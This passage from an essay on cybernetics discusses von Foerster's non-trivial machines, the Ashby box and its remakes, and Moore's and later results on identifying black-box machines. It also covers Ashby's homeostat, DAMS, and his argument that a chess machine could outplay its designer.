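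Glanville would reply that an observer can never be as certain of a non-trivial machine as of a trivial one, because the non-trivial machine's behaviour may change. A clockmaker could, for example, build a clock that skips every thousandth stroke. But the same doubt applies to machines that look trivial. An outsider who has watched a machine add 2 a million times cannot rule out a hidden counter that will make it add 3 next time. Only someone who already knows that the machine is trivial can have the certainty Glanville has in mind.

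Now suppose the parity checker has a reset button that returns it to state A. If a user presses the button before every input, the machine always gives 0 for a 0 and 1 for a 1, so in use it is trivial. If the user presses it only before each series of inputs, the same series always produces the same outputs, and the machine is still trivial if a whole series counts as one input. Whether a machine is trivial therefore depends partly on what people treat as an input and how they use the machine. People who restart a misbehaving computer rely on much the same effect. Such a button is often missing, and Nizami quotes Ashby's remark that it is "very common in practice" for a black box to have states that an experimenter cannot return to at will.

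An outsider may also be unable to work out the rule of a trivial machine, despite Glanville's comment that with such a machine "there is never anything to learn". A trivial machine that takes a row of 64 binary digits and outputs a single digit has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An outsider who tried a billion of them every second would need about 584 years to complete the table. The number of possible machines of this kind is 2 to the power 2⁶⁴, which has more than five billion billion digits. The figure for von Foerster's largest non-trivial machine, 2²⁰⁴⁸, has only 617. By his way of counting, this trivial machine is therefore much harder to analyse than that non-trivial one.

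In practice, how easily an outsider can work out the machine depends largely on what it does. It might compare the numbers formed by its first 32 and last 32 input digits, and give a 1 if the first number is larger. Its builder could explain that in a sentence, and an outsider might guess it after a few dozen tests. The machine might instead scramble its input with a good cipher and a fixed secret key, and give the first digit of the result. It would still be trivial, but a few dozen tests would tell an outsider almost nothing. A large number of inputs and a hidden internal state are separate obstacles, and a machine can have either or both.

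### Fischer's Enigma objection

Fischer (2013) gives the most detailed criticism of the non-trivial machine in *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas*. He argues that it is equivalent to the Enigma, Nazi Germany's cipher machine, and speculates that the Enigma may have inspired it, by way of Turing and Ashby. He mainly objects that von Foerster presented the machine and the surprising schoolchild as examples of the same thing, although such a machine cannot account for human spontaneity.

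The Enigma looked somewhat like a typewriter, with 26 keys and 26 lamps. As Fischer describes it, pressing a key sent a current through a set of rotors, each with its own irregular wiring, and lit the lamp for a different letter. Each keystroke also turned the first rotor by one twenty-sixth of a revolution, and after 26 keystrokes the second rotor advanced one position, as in a car's mileage counter. Three rotors give 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions. In each position the Enigma was a 26-letter anagram machine, much like the one von Foerster used for his love letters, but each keystroke changed the anagram.

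"Equivalent" is a little too strong. The Enigma is better seen as a special kind of non-trivial machine, because its rotors moved in the same way whichever letter the operator typed, while in the general non-trivial machine the next state can depend on the input. This doesn't weaken Fischer's objection, because what he says about the machine's limits also applies to the general kind.

The designer imposes those limits by fixing the sets of inputs, states and outputs in advance. The Enigma could surprise its users with any of 26 letters, but it could not produce a Chinese character. A child who answers an arithmetic question with a colour has gone outside the set of allowed answers. Fischer thinks people can widen and narrow these sets for themselves, and he calls the non-trivial machine "crude at best" as a model of human inventiveness.

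A defender of von Foerster could answer that the set of outputs depends on how the observer describes them. "Green" is a strange output if the possible outputs are numbers, but a machine that prints strings of letters could easily print it. This reply accommodates the schoolchild's answer, but neither it nor von Foerster's machine explains why the child thought of green. Fischer accepts that engineers could build machines whose ranges of inputs and outputs change. He therefore objects to treating people as non-trivial machines in von Foerster's sense, and leaves open how inventive some other machine might be.

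### Outsiders and builders

The Enigma would have been useless if nobody could predict its behaviour. To turn a message back into German, the recipient needed a machine set to the same starting position as the sender's, so that it would go through the same changes. Both operators found this position in a secret code book. Fischer therefore says that the Enigma is extremely difficult for an outsider to determine but "perfectly determinable" to those who developed it and understand its setup. Both conditions are necessary. An engineer who had designed the rotors but had no code book would have known how the machine was built but not its current state, and could not simply have read an intercepted message.

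Von Foerster makes the same distinction in a 1984 passage, quoted by Nizami, about a machine with two internal states that accepts the letters A, U, S and T. A tester who enters a series of As gets only 0s, and a series of Us gives only 1s. The letter S gives a 1 the first time and a 0 the second. Von Foerster calls this unpleasant "for one who does not know the inner workings of the machine", but adds that "we could have predicted that", because S switches the machine into its other state. The sequence USA gives 111 or 000, depending on the starting state.

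*Molecular Ethology* states in general terms that once the sets of inputs, outputs and states and the two rules are given, the machine's series of outputs is "completely determined" by its series of inputs. Von Foerster also considers two machines connected only to each other, so nothing outside can affect them. He writes that their behaviour is "also completely predictable" if someone knows all their values at one moment.

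Von Foerster's definition therefore limits what an outside observer can find out, but it does not by itself limit a builder who has the table and knows the present state. A builder who knows that the two-state anagram machine is in state 1 can predict that pressing C, A and B will produce D, C and D.

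## The Ashby box and the limits of experimenting from outside

Someone who knows neither the table nor the present state has to experiment. In the 1960s, at the Biological Computer Laboratory, Ashby built a device for people to experiment on, now known as the Ashby box. Fischer and Andrei Cretu describe it in a chapter of *Frictions* (2023), a collection edited by Diego Gómez-Venegas. The device is an aluminium box with two toggle switches and two lamps. Each switch can be up or down and each lamp on or off, so there are four input patterns and four output patterns. Flipping a switch changes the lamps in a way that is very hard to predict, and rumbling from inside shows that the mechanism is electromechanical.

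Few people know what that mechanism is. Ricardo Uribe, who had designed circuits at the laboratory, looked after the box from the mid-1970s until he died in 2019. He told Fischer that nobody else was allowed to open it, and that he opened it only when it needed "a drop of oil". The box is now in the University of Illinois archives.

### Two anecdotes and a number

The box owes much of its reputation to two anecdotes. In his 1993 lecture, von Foerster recalled that Ashby gave it to some graduate students who wanted to work with him, and asked them to find out by morning how it worked. Von Foerster, who kept late hours, found them filling in tables and told them to give up, but they replied that they almost had it. At six in the morning they were still there, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities, and they relaxed.

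The other anecdote is Umpleby's memory of Ashby at his kitchen table. In *Anecdotes*, Umpleby implies that Ashby failed, without saying so, by asking how much harder it must be to work out a human being if a person can't solve so simple a machine. He also remembers only one of the switches changing the box's internal configuration, while Fischer and Cretu write that both do.

Both men were recalling events from decades earlier. Neither mentions what the solvers knew beforehand, and it matters a great deal whether the students knew how many internal states to look for. The stories are good evidence that the box baffled people for a night or so, but not that it was impossible to solve.

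The number 10¹²⁶ also can't be reconstructed from von Foerster's story, and he may have misremembered it. He says that the box had four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, for which his own formula gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion machines. If the count includes the rule for the next state, each of the 16 combinations of state and input can lead to any of four outputs and any of four next states, which gives 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tables. His formula also gives far too few machines with the 24 states that he mentions a few sentences later. Perhaps he meant four switches and four lamps, which would make 16 input patterns and 16 output patterns. With four states, that gives about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ tables, which is still too few.

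Fischer and Cretu worked backwards from 10¹²⁶. A machine with the box's switches and lamps behaves in each state like one of 256 trivial machines, so they looked for the power of 256 closest to that number and found 256⁵², or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵. The 52 interested them because the uniselector, a common type of rotary switch in old telephone exchanges, had 52 positions, and Ashby had used uniselectors before. Their calculation leaves out the rule for the next state, which is correct for a switch that always moves on by one position. It's a clever guess, but it means von Foerster was wrong about the four states.

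### Remakes of the box

Fischer and Cretu then built two boxes on this principle, a closed one with a 26-position uniselector and an open one with 52 positions. They wired each position as a different trivial machine, chosen at random. In one position, for example, both lamps are on whenever the first switch is off. When the first switch is on, the second switch determines whether one lamp is on or neither. Every flip of a switch also sends a pulse that moves the uniselector to its next position, where the wiring is different.

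The builders found their own boxes unpredictable, with "fleeting illusions of predictability", and generally indistinguishable from the original, which Fischer had used in 2008. They also noticed that some of the screws were in the same places and that the lamps in both often flashed briefly as the state changed. These are impressions rather than results of a controlled comparison. The builders chose not to compare the insides, out of respect for Ashby's wishes.

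Fischer designed a later, handheld remake with Hengjie Li because so few people can get at the original. It replaces the old telephone parts with a microcontroller, and is meant to recreate the experience of using the box and to show how little a person can safely infer from experience. In *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context*, Vivian Xu and Benjamin Bacon (2025) ask how anyone would evaluate whether this version succeeds. The same question applies to the earlier remakes, because a builder who finds a box baffling still doesn't know how long a methodical stranger would need to solve it.

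*Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) presents an algorithm for a controller that learns to control boxes of this type. Cretu suggests, based on Ashby's journal, that Ashby may have meant the box as an example of the surroundings in which an "artificial brain" would have to work. He concludes that the controller must itself be non-trivial, and must be able to build, dismantle and rebuild its own way of responding as it learns. The first requirement is fairly obvious, since anything that keeps track of a uniselector's position needs an internal state. But if a controller can learn the box at all, von Foerster went too far when he said in a later interview that "you can't crack the code of that machine".

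### Ashby's black-box method

Engineers thought about closed boxes before Ashby did. In 1937 the German engineer Richard Feldtkeller described an unknown circuit as a closed box with four terminals, and remarked that the "box" might stretch from a broadcasting aerial to a distant receiver. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled a meeting at Princeton in January 1945 about two imaginary boxes captured from the Germans. The first had exploded when opened, and the scientists at the meeting had to decide how to find out what the second one did.

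Ashby thought the problem was much more general. *Building the Observer into the System* (Chris Fields, 2014) starts from his remark that the theory of the black box is "merely the theory of real objects or systems", with close attention to what information an observer gets from the object and how. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks how an experimenter should proceed with such a box, which of its properties can be discovered, and which methods are efficient.

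Ashby's experimenter begins by writing down every input and output in the order they occur. Ashby called this record the protocol, and he held that everything an outside observer can learn about the box comes from rearranging the protocol. The experimenter looks for combinations that occur more than once and checks whether the same thing follows each time. If it does, the experimenter can start to write a table. If it doesn't, the description is missing something that affects the result.

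In the parity checker example, the inputs were 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the outputs were 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A table based on the input alone fails, because the first two inputs are both 1 but their outputs differ. The experimenter might then try basing the table on both the input and the previous output. The first step has no previous output, but each of the other four steps supplies one line of the table.

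| Previous output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

After five inputs, the experimenter has a complete table without knowing anything about the relay or the starting state. Each line rests on a single observation, so the experimenter should keep pressing buttons to check whether a later step contradicts any of them. The previous output can stand in for the hidden state here because the two always match. With a machine where they don't, the experimenter might have to look back two or ten steps.

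Here the previous output substitutes for a state that the experimenter can't see, as the history of the switch does in Ashby's example of the calculator with a magnetic tape. The box therefore gains a "memory" only in the experimenter's description of it.

Identification means working out the table. A person can do this without learning how the machine is built, because the finished table fits any mechanism that behaves the same way.

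### Counting machines and counting observations

Ashby's 10¹²⁶ possibilities consoled the students because the number made the task seem hopeless. But a single observation can eliminate a large share of the possibilities. In twenty questions, for example, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The two lamps can show four patterns, so each reading gives at most two bits. A four-state box has 16¹⁶, or 2⁶⁴, possible tables, so identifying one takes 64 bits. The minimum is therefore 32 readings, or slightly fewer, because tables that differ only in the names of the states behave alike. For 10¹²⁶ possibilities, the minimum is 210 readings. For von Foerster's 2²⁰⁴⁸ machines, it is still only 1,024 readings, which would take less than three hours at one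 reading every ten seconds.

These figures are lower bounds. An experimenter reaches them only if every reading divides the remaining candidates into four equal groups, which is usually impossible to arrange. Still, the figures show that a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make identification impossible.

In 1954 Ashby completed an earlier machine, which he called the black box, with four switches, four lamps, a plugboard and a crank. Each turn of the crank copied the old lamp pattern into a memory, then set the new pattern from the switches and the memory according to how the operator had wired the plugboard. There are 16 switch patterns and 16 old lamp patterns, so a full table of the machine's behaviour has 256 lines, and there are 16²⁵⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, possible tables. But the machine's state is the last lamp pattern, which anyone can see. An outsider who knew this could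 fill in one line with each turn of the crank, and would need 256 turns plus some extra ones to reach combinations not yet tried.

Ashby wanted to know whether an operator could make this machine produce a chosen pattern. He found that this depended heavily on the wiring, and that in many cases the operator had little or no control. An outsider could therefore be unable to reach some lines of the table, although those lines would then not affect what the machine did.

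The remakes of the Ashby box are easier still, at least for someone who knows the principle. Fischer and Cretu calculate that an experimenter needs "almost 422 bits" to predict the 52-position version. Of these, 416 describe the wiring and about 5.7 give the uniselector's position. Without this information, they write, the device appears "forever enigmatic". But a stranger who knows that the box contains a 52-position switch, which moves one place at every flip, can call the present position number 1 and doesn't need to know the builders' number for it.

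If the stranger flips one switch at a time, the number of switches in the up position alternates between odd and even. Because a full turn has 52 positions, an even number, each position always occurs with an odd number of switches up or always with an even number. Only two of the four switch patterns can therefore occur at each position, which leaves 52 × 2 = 104 lines to fill in. The stranger can do this in two full turns by using one pattern at each position on the first turn and the other on the second. That takes 104 readings, or about 17 minutes at the same pace as before. From then on the stranger can predict every result of flipping one switch at a time. Flipping both switches together brings in the other two patterns at each position and doubles the work.

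The stranger doesn't need anyone to explain the principle, because repeatedly flipping the same switch up and down makes the sequence of lamps repeat every 52 flips, which is a strong hint. The right guess about a machine's structure can therefore help far more than the number of possible tables suggests. This doesn't show that the original box is as easy to work out, because nobody outside a small circle knows whether it contains such a switch.

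### What no experiment can find out

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that, whatever finite experiment a person performs on a machine from outside, some other machine would have given exactly the same results but would behave differently later. The doubt about the machine that had added 2 a million times therefore applies to every machine. A hidden counter could always change the machine's behavior just after the test ends.

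Moore also showed that some finite experiment will identify a machine if the experimenter knows the largest number of states it could have and the machine can get from any state to any other. The limit on the number of states helps because it rules out large hidden counters.

A builder often has such a bound when a stranger doesn't. A builder who has forgotten how a box is wired, but remembers that it stores its state in four relays, knows that it has at most 16 states. Even this bound assumes that the relays still work, which is why Uribe's drop of oil matters.

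Moore also proved that in some machines any two states respond differently to some test, but no single experiment can always reveal which state the machine started in. A box with three states is enough to show this. Pressing either of its two buttons gives the output below, and then always puts the box in state A.

| Starting state | Output if the first press is 0 | Output if the first press is 1 |
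|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter who presses 0 and sees a 0 knows that the box was in A or B. Pressing 1 first would have told these two apart, but pressing it now will not, because the box is in A either way. Starting with 1 can leave B and C confused instead. In both cases, the first press destroys the evidence needed to finish identifying the starting state. Someone with two copies of the box in the same state could press 0 on one and 1 on the other, and the two outputs together would identify that state.

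The loss is the same for a builder who has the complete table. The builder knows for certain that the box is in state A now and can predict everything it will do from here on. But the builder may be unable to explain an odd result from yesterday, because that result depended on a state the box has since left.

### A lock with ten digits

The information bound assumes that readings are informative, but some machines give readings that are almost worthless. Moore used combination locks to show how long it can take to identify such machines. An electronic lock, for example, might have ten digit keys, a clear key and a lamp. The lamp lights only if someone presses the clear key and then ten particular digits in the right order. After a single wrong digit, the lamp stays dark until someone clears the lock and starts again.

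This small machine needs 11 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to nine, and one for having gone wrong. With 11 keys, its table has 121 lines. Choosing among the 10¹⁰ possible combinations takes just over 33 bits, so the information bound for a single lamp is 34 readings.

A stranger may need ten billion tries to find the lock's combination, because each try that leaves the lamp dark after ten digits rules out only one. At one try per second, going through them all would take about 317 years. The lock is far harder to identify than the remade Ashby box, which a methodical stranger could solve in a morning, even though the lock has far fewer possible tables.

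### Help from a teacher

Even with a long and informative record, the experimenter still has to find a table that fits it. A few hundred readings of a four-state box would usually fit only one table, ignoring the names of the states. Finding that table with pencil and paper in one night is hard, which may be what the students discovered. A computer could easily find it for a box that small, but the work can grow very quickly with the number of states.

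In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest machine that fits a given record is NP-hard, so an efficient method that worked in every case would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that accepting a larger machine, or any other rule that predicts well, does not remove the difficulty in general. They constructed machines whose answers depend on hard problems that cryptographers rely on, such as factoring very large numbers. Anyone who could learn from random examples, in a reasonable time, to predict these machines even slightly better than by guessing could also break well-known ciphers.

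Their result depends on those ciphers being secure, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It is also about the worst cases. Many machines that people encounter may be much easier to figure out, because their makers wanted them to be usable and didn't try to hide how they work.

Dana Angluin had shown in 1987 how much easier the task becomes with help. Her algorithm learns machines that output yes or no for a series of inputs. It can test the machine on any series, always from the same starting state. It can also submit a complete table to a teacher, who must either confirm that it is right or supply a series of inputs on which the table and the machine disagree.

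The algorithm treats two histories as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them. With the parity checker, it would start from state A and find that a 1 gives the answer 1. After one earlier 1, another 1 gives the answer 0, so the empty history and the history of a single 1 must lead to different states. After two earlier 1s, or after a 0, the answers match those from the start. The algorithm would therefore propose a two-state table, which the teacher would accept. In general, it makes fewer wrong proposals than the machine has states, and its running time grows moderately with the number of states and the length of the teacher's examples.

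The teacher provides a great deal of help, however. If the machine is the ten-digit lock, the algorithm's first hypothesis will probably be that the lamp never lights. To show that this is wrong, the teacher has to give a series of inputs that lights it, which reveals the combination. The algorithm avoids the ten billion tries because the teacher already knew the answer.

Being able to reset the machine matters less than having a teacher. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a way to learn without resets, but their method still relied on a teacher's counterexamples. The lock's clear key lets a stranger reset it at will, yet doesn't make the combination any easier to find. Without a teacher, an experimenter can test a proposed table on random inputs and will probably find any fault that shows up often, but is very unlikely to find the one series in ten billion that opens the lock.

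### A builder who has lost track of the state

These obstacles are all much smaller for a builder who has the machine's table and has only lost track of its current state. Moore proved that if a machine has *n* states and any two of them can be told apart, a series of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs is enough to determine which state it is in at the end. This is 6 inputs for a machine with four states and 1,326 for one with 52. The builder doesn't have to work out the table or the starting state.

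Often far fewer inputs are enough. Suppose the builder of the 52-position remake has kept a list of its wiring but doesn't know the uniselector's position. With random wiring, each wrong position has about one chance in four of matching a given reading. After five readings, there is about a 5 per cent chance that any of the 51 wrong positions will match all of them. The builder of the lock only needs to press the clear key and enter the ten digits. Builders can also open their machines or add a lamp that displays the state, so they may not have to experiment from outside.

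Ashby's evening at the kitchen table is therefore puzzling if he had a wiring list. He may not have kept one, in which case he knew little more than his students, though he would have known what parts the box contained. Or he may have known the table of the box's behavior and been looking for a shorter explanation of it, like the rule about odd and even numbers that sums up the parity checker. If he had wired the box at random, there was probably no such rule to find.

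A builder also loses most of the advantage when a system has an enormous number of possible states and its outputs reveal little about them. The builder of the ten-digit lock knew the combination because it was wired in. Many locks instead let the customer choose a combination, which is then stored in memory as part of the lock's internal state. A manufacturer who has every drawing of such a lock but doesn't know the customer's choice faces the same ten billion possible combinations as a thief.

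## Ashby's own machines and the question of outplaying the designer

In the 1940s and 1950s, Ashby built machines that found their own internal settings. He deliberately gave up knowing those settings in advance, hoping the machines would find ones he hadn't thought of. Ashby reported in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that when he began, many people denied that a machine could be fully determinate and still reorganise itself.

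### The homeostat

Ashby built and demonstrated the homeostat in 1948 as a model of how a brain adapts to its surroundings. It had four units, each with a swinging needle on top. According to Pickering's *Sketches of Another Future* (2010), the needle dipped into a pool of water with a voltage across it, and the unit turned an incoming current into an outgoing one. The units fed current to one another, so the effect of pushing one needle spread through the machine and back to that needle.

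The strength and direction of the connections determined whether the needles then settled. Suppose a simplified version has two units, where needle 1 always moves to twice the last reading of needle 2, and needle 2 moves to 0.8 times the last reading of needle 1. If someone pushes needle 1 to 1, needle 2 goes to 0.8, then needle 1 to 1.6, needle 2 to 1.28 and needle 1 to 2.56. The disturbance keeps growing because each trip round the loop multiplies it by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

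Ashby's machine could correct this. If a unit's output went beyond a set limit, a relay tripped and moved a uniselector, the rotary telephone switch that Fischer and Cretu later used in their boxes. The new position changed the strength of a connection or reversed its direction. If the limit in the simplified version is 2.5 and the switch's next position replaces the factor of 2 with 0.5, needle 2 now goes to about 2.05, needle 1 to 1.02, needle 2 to 0.82 and needle 1 to 0.41, and the disturbance dies away. If the next position had given a factor of 3, the disturbance would have grown again and the switch would have moved to another position.

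Each of the four uniselectors had 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers and wired them in. He specified the limits, the relays and the rule for trying another position, but not which combination the machine would settle on. If a bystander reversed one of Ashby's connections, the machine would usually search for a different combination that kept the needles central.

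Ashby can easily close this gap in his knowledge, because he lacks only the homeostat's present state. Once the needles have stopped, he can read the positions of the four switches, look up the values he wired to them and calculate why that arrangement is stable.

According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby said that his homeostat really thinks, at least in the sense that it acts on its own when its situation changes. The magazine pointed out that the same is true of a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, later doubted that anyone could speak of learning in "a machine that so relentlessly ignores its experience". Their complaint was fair, because when a new disturbance set the switches moving, the homeostat lost the arrangement that had dealt with the old one.

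### DAMS

Ashby wanted his next machine, DAMS ("dispersive and multistable system"), to keep what it had learnt and to surprise him. In the homeostat, every part affected every other part all the time. In DAMS, neon lamps connected the electronic valves, and a neon lamp conducts only when the voltage across it passes a threshold. Ashby expected some parts to become inactive once they had adapted, which would cut them off from the rest and protect them while other parts went on searching. The machine would then be able to add a second adaptation to the first.

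Ashby first tried to design DAMS properly but couldn't trace the possibilities from design to performance. He then decided that his theory made the effort unnecessary. In his journal he told himself to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". When the machine had only ten valves, he noted that it had already proved exceedingly difficult to understand. According to *Other Index 4*, Ashby's card index to his notes on DAMS, it eventually consisted of 100 randomly connected valves.

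Ashby had a fair amount of formal knowledge of how DAMS was built. His cards refer to equations for it, to calculations of its stability and to at least thirteen versions of it. On one card he wrote that the machine was harder to understand because "the other conditions have no 'usual' values", which explains his bafflement better than ignorance of the wiring would. A mechanic who changes a car's spark plugs can assume that the fuel pump and the battery are working normally. Someone who changed one valve in DAMS could not assume a normal condition for the other 99, and the effect of the change could depend on all of them.

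Looking at DAMS didn't help much either. Ashby noted that an observer sees little variety in a machine's behaviour unless a broad channel connects the observer to the parts that store its state. An entry from September 1951 in *Volume 14* of his journal records the advice "Let DAMS keep moving" and notes that a demonstrator should keep disturbing it slightly. By the end of that year, Ashby had concluded in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951) that DAMS was too small to show multistability.

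Ashby had once thought of writing a book about building DAMS, but he left the machine alone from March 1953 until August 1956. Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, writes that Ashby's quest for a synthetic brain foundered with DAMS. The gap is weaker evidence of defeat than it looks, because Ashby had other work. *Other Index 13*, his index of personal notes, shows that he decided during those years to write *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, apparently at his father's suggestion.

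Ashby returned to the subject and worked out a likely reason for the failure. *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956) runs into 1957, and he concluded in an entry from that year that states of equilibrium "must be specially fostered" because they are "vanishingly few" in a general random system. A whole machine is at rest only when every part is, so if the parts are independent, their probabilities of being at rest multiply. If each of 100 parts has an even chance of being at rest in a given state, the chance that the whole machine is at rest is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If each part has a 99 per cent chance, the chance for the whole machine is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Ashby concluded that a builder who doesn't match the parts to one another has to choose parts that are each at rest in many conditions.

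This calculation treats DAMS as a more idealised machine than it was, but it suggests that relying on random connections was a mistake. It also means that Ashby quite possibly spent about two years watching for a pattern of stability that did not exist. A designer can fail to explain a machine because the explanation is hard or because no short explanation would fit its behaviour, and the two cases look much the same to someone working on the machine.

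Ashby decided to build a second version, DAMS Mark II. The last card about the original machine reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus." He noted that relays could do everything he wanted, and *Other Index 4½*, the cards for the new machine, contains the instruction "My artificial brain must concentrate on selection."

That card is a single line in a private index, so it is weak evidence that Ashby never understood his own machine. He may have meant that in 1950 he didn't yet know how rare equilibria are, which he had learned by the time he wrote the card. In that case, his understanding had improved. The card does show that he built DAMS without knowing what would come of it, and that he gained that knowledge years later from theory, not from the machine's circuits.

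### The chess argument

Ashby told Time that the method for making such a machine play chess was now clear, though he couldn't say how long it would take. By then, the idea that a program could beat its designer no longer seemed outlandish. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) said that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", who could respond by weakening its play.

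In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. This question is more general than whether a machine can beat its designer at chess, which it might do simply by calculating faster and without mistakes. One traditional argument for the existence of God takes it as obvious that the answer to Ashby's question is no, since it infers from the design in living things that something at least as intelligent must have made them.

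Ashby's argument starts from the designer's limits. If a position allows 30 legal moves and the designer knows three good ones, a machine that chooses from the designer's list can never play a fourth. A machine that draws its moves from a random source, such as electrical noise, will eventually try all 30, including any that the designer would have dismissed. In his 1951 journal, Ashby calls the best of these "super" moves. Most random moves are terrible, so the machine also needs a way to discard them. It can record the results of the games that follow each move and drop the moves that lose.

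The designer can build this counter without knowing which move will win most often. Suppose the designer's favourite move wins half its games and an unlisted move wins 60 per cent. After a few hundred games with each, the difference will usually be clear, and the machine will choose a move that its designer couldn't have supplied. This doesn't conflict with step 2 of the maker's argument, since the rules, the noise and the opponents' replies together fix what the machine does, though the designer supplied only the rules.

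According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the machine's true designer is its builder combined with the environment that sends it information. Ashby thought that natural selection worked in the same way. In his journal, he called both evolution and the homeostat "information-amplifiers", and in one entry he suggested that cleverness may be only what remains after nonsense is eliminated.

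He also saw a difficulty with the plan, noting in a 1951 entry that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". A brilliant sacrifice on move 20 will usually lose if the machine can't follow it up, and a counter that registers only the final result will then eliminate the sacrifice. The machine has to work out which of its forty or so moves caused the loss, and a single result provides almost no information about that.

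### Bigelow and Wiesner on random search

In March 1952 Ashby presented his ideas at the ninth Macy conference, one of the New York meetings whose proceedings von Foerster edited. Two engineers were particularly hard to convince. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener and was then chief engineer of a computer at Princeton, said that the homeostat might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it randomly operated. Ashby corrected him at once, explaining that the random numbers had stayed the same since he wired them in, and that whether a switch moved depended entirely on whether a needle was inside its limits.

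The objection behind these exchanges, which applied to the whole argument, was that noise contains no information about chess, so it is hard to see how adding it could make a machine play better. Ashby recorded afterwards that Bigelow insisted random searching has no advantage over systematic searching. A machine could try the first legal move, then the second, and so on.

Bigelow was right on the narrow point. If only one of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations were stable, a search that never repeated itself would need about 195,000 trials on average, and one that drew combinations at random would need twice as many. If 1,000 combinations were stable, both searches would need about 390. On average, random search is therefore never much better than a search without repeats, and at worst it takes twice as long.

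Ashby kept thinking about this after he got home, and noted in his journal that a supposedly systematic search of more than 10¹⁵ possibilities is in effect random for the portion it covers. At a million trials a second, trying 10¹⁵ possibilities takes about 32 years. Anyone who stops sooner has only taken a sample, and unless they know something about where the solutions lie, one sample is as good as another. A random order does give some protection against bad luck, such as all the failures coming early in the numbering.

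The chess argument requires a supply of candidates wider than the designer's own ideas. The supply doesn't have to be random, and a plain list of legal moves will do. Noise contains no information about chess, but this objection doesn't defeat the argument, because the machine gets its information from the results of games rather than from the noise or the designer. If every game ends in a win or a loss, each result supplies at most one bit, so a machine needs at least ten results, and usually far more, to pick out the best of 1,024 ways of playing.

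### Design as selection

Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), which *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* reprints. He observed that a workman whose muscles supply a tenth of a horsepower may have a thousand available from machines. If someone could amplify intelligence in the same ratio, a person could bring an IQ of a million to a problem. Searching for gifted people could not achieve this, since tests had found nobody with an IQ over 200.

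To amplify intelligence, Ashby had to define it, and he proposed that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who doodles long enough will write a correct equation from trigonometry. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air were coded as binary symbols, they would produce one such equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he doodles false equations just as readily. Mathematical training makes him "not more but less productive", because he produces fewer false equations.

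Ashby then addressed a version of the maker's argument, the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He answered that a medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could similarly have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but burning the coal can release much more energy than lifting it takes.

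Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve but not the stones it will catch. Ashby's best example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit because there are two options. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits.

His proposed solving-machine does the same for society. The designer sets conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine is coupled to the economy so that it can come to rest only when all the conditions hold. Until then it keeps making changes, as the homeostat did by moving its switches. Bigelow had mocked this principle at the Macy conference. He said that if someone keeps banging a box with a hole in the bottom, a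 ball inside will fall out, and by Ashby's standard it has learnt something. The comparison is fairer than he intended, because the person who made the hole didn't have to plan the ball's route when the banging provided variation and the hole provided selection.

The obvious problem is how long this would take. Ashby illustrated it with a chess example in which each side has ten pieces with six possible moves each. He calculated that looking two moves ahead for both players, at a million possibilities a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. But he mistakenly assumed that all ten pieces move at once. Only one piece moves each turn, so there are about 60 choices a turn. Four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which would take about 13 seconds to examine.

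His general point about time still holds, and so does his remedy. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possible values each, testing whole combinations means searching 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, which no computer will ever do. If each component can be tested separately, the search takes only 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one test a second. It also helps to know where solutions tend to lie. In another of his examples, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials to find a solution when solutions are scattered at random, and about 2.4 after learning that they cluster in certain parts of the board.

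The argument answers the critic, but it uses "intelligence" too loosely. The secretary who makes a 15.6-bit selection isn't wiser than her employer, because an alphabetical directory makes the selection easy. Counting bits measures how many alternatives someone has excluded, not how hard they were to tell apart. Ashby was more modest about what he had built. In 1952 he judged that the homeostat's amplification factor was less than one, and added that he had been the first to point this out. Picking one combination from 390,625 is a selection of under 19 bits, and he had surely made more choices than that in building the machine.

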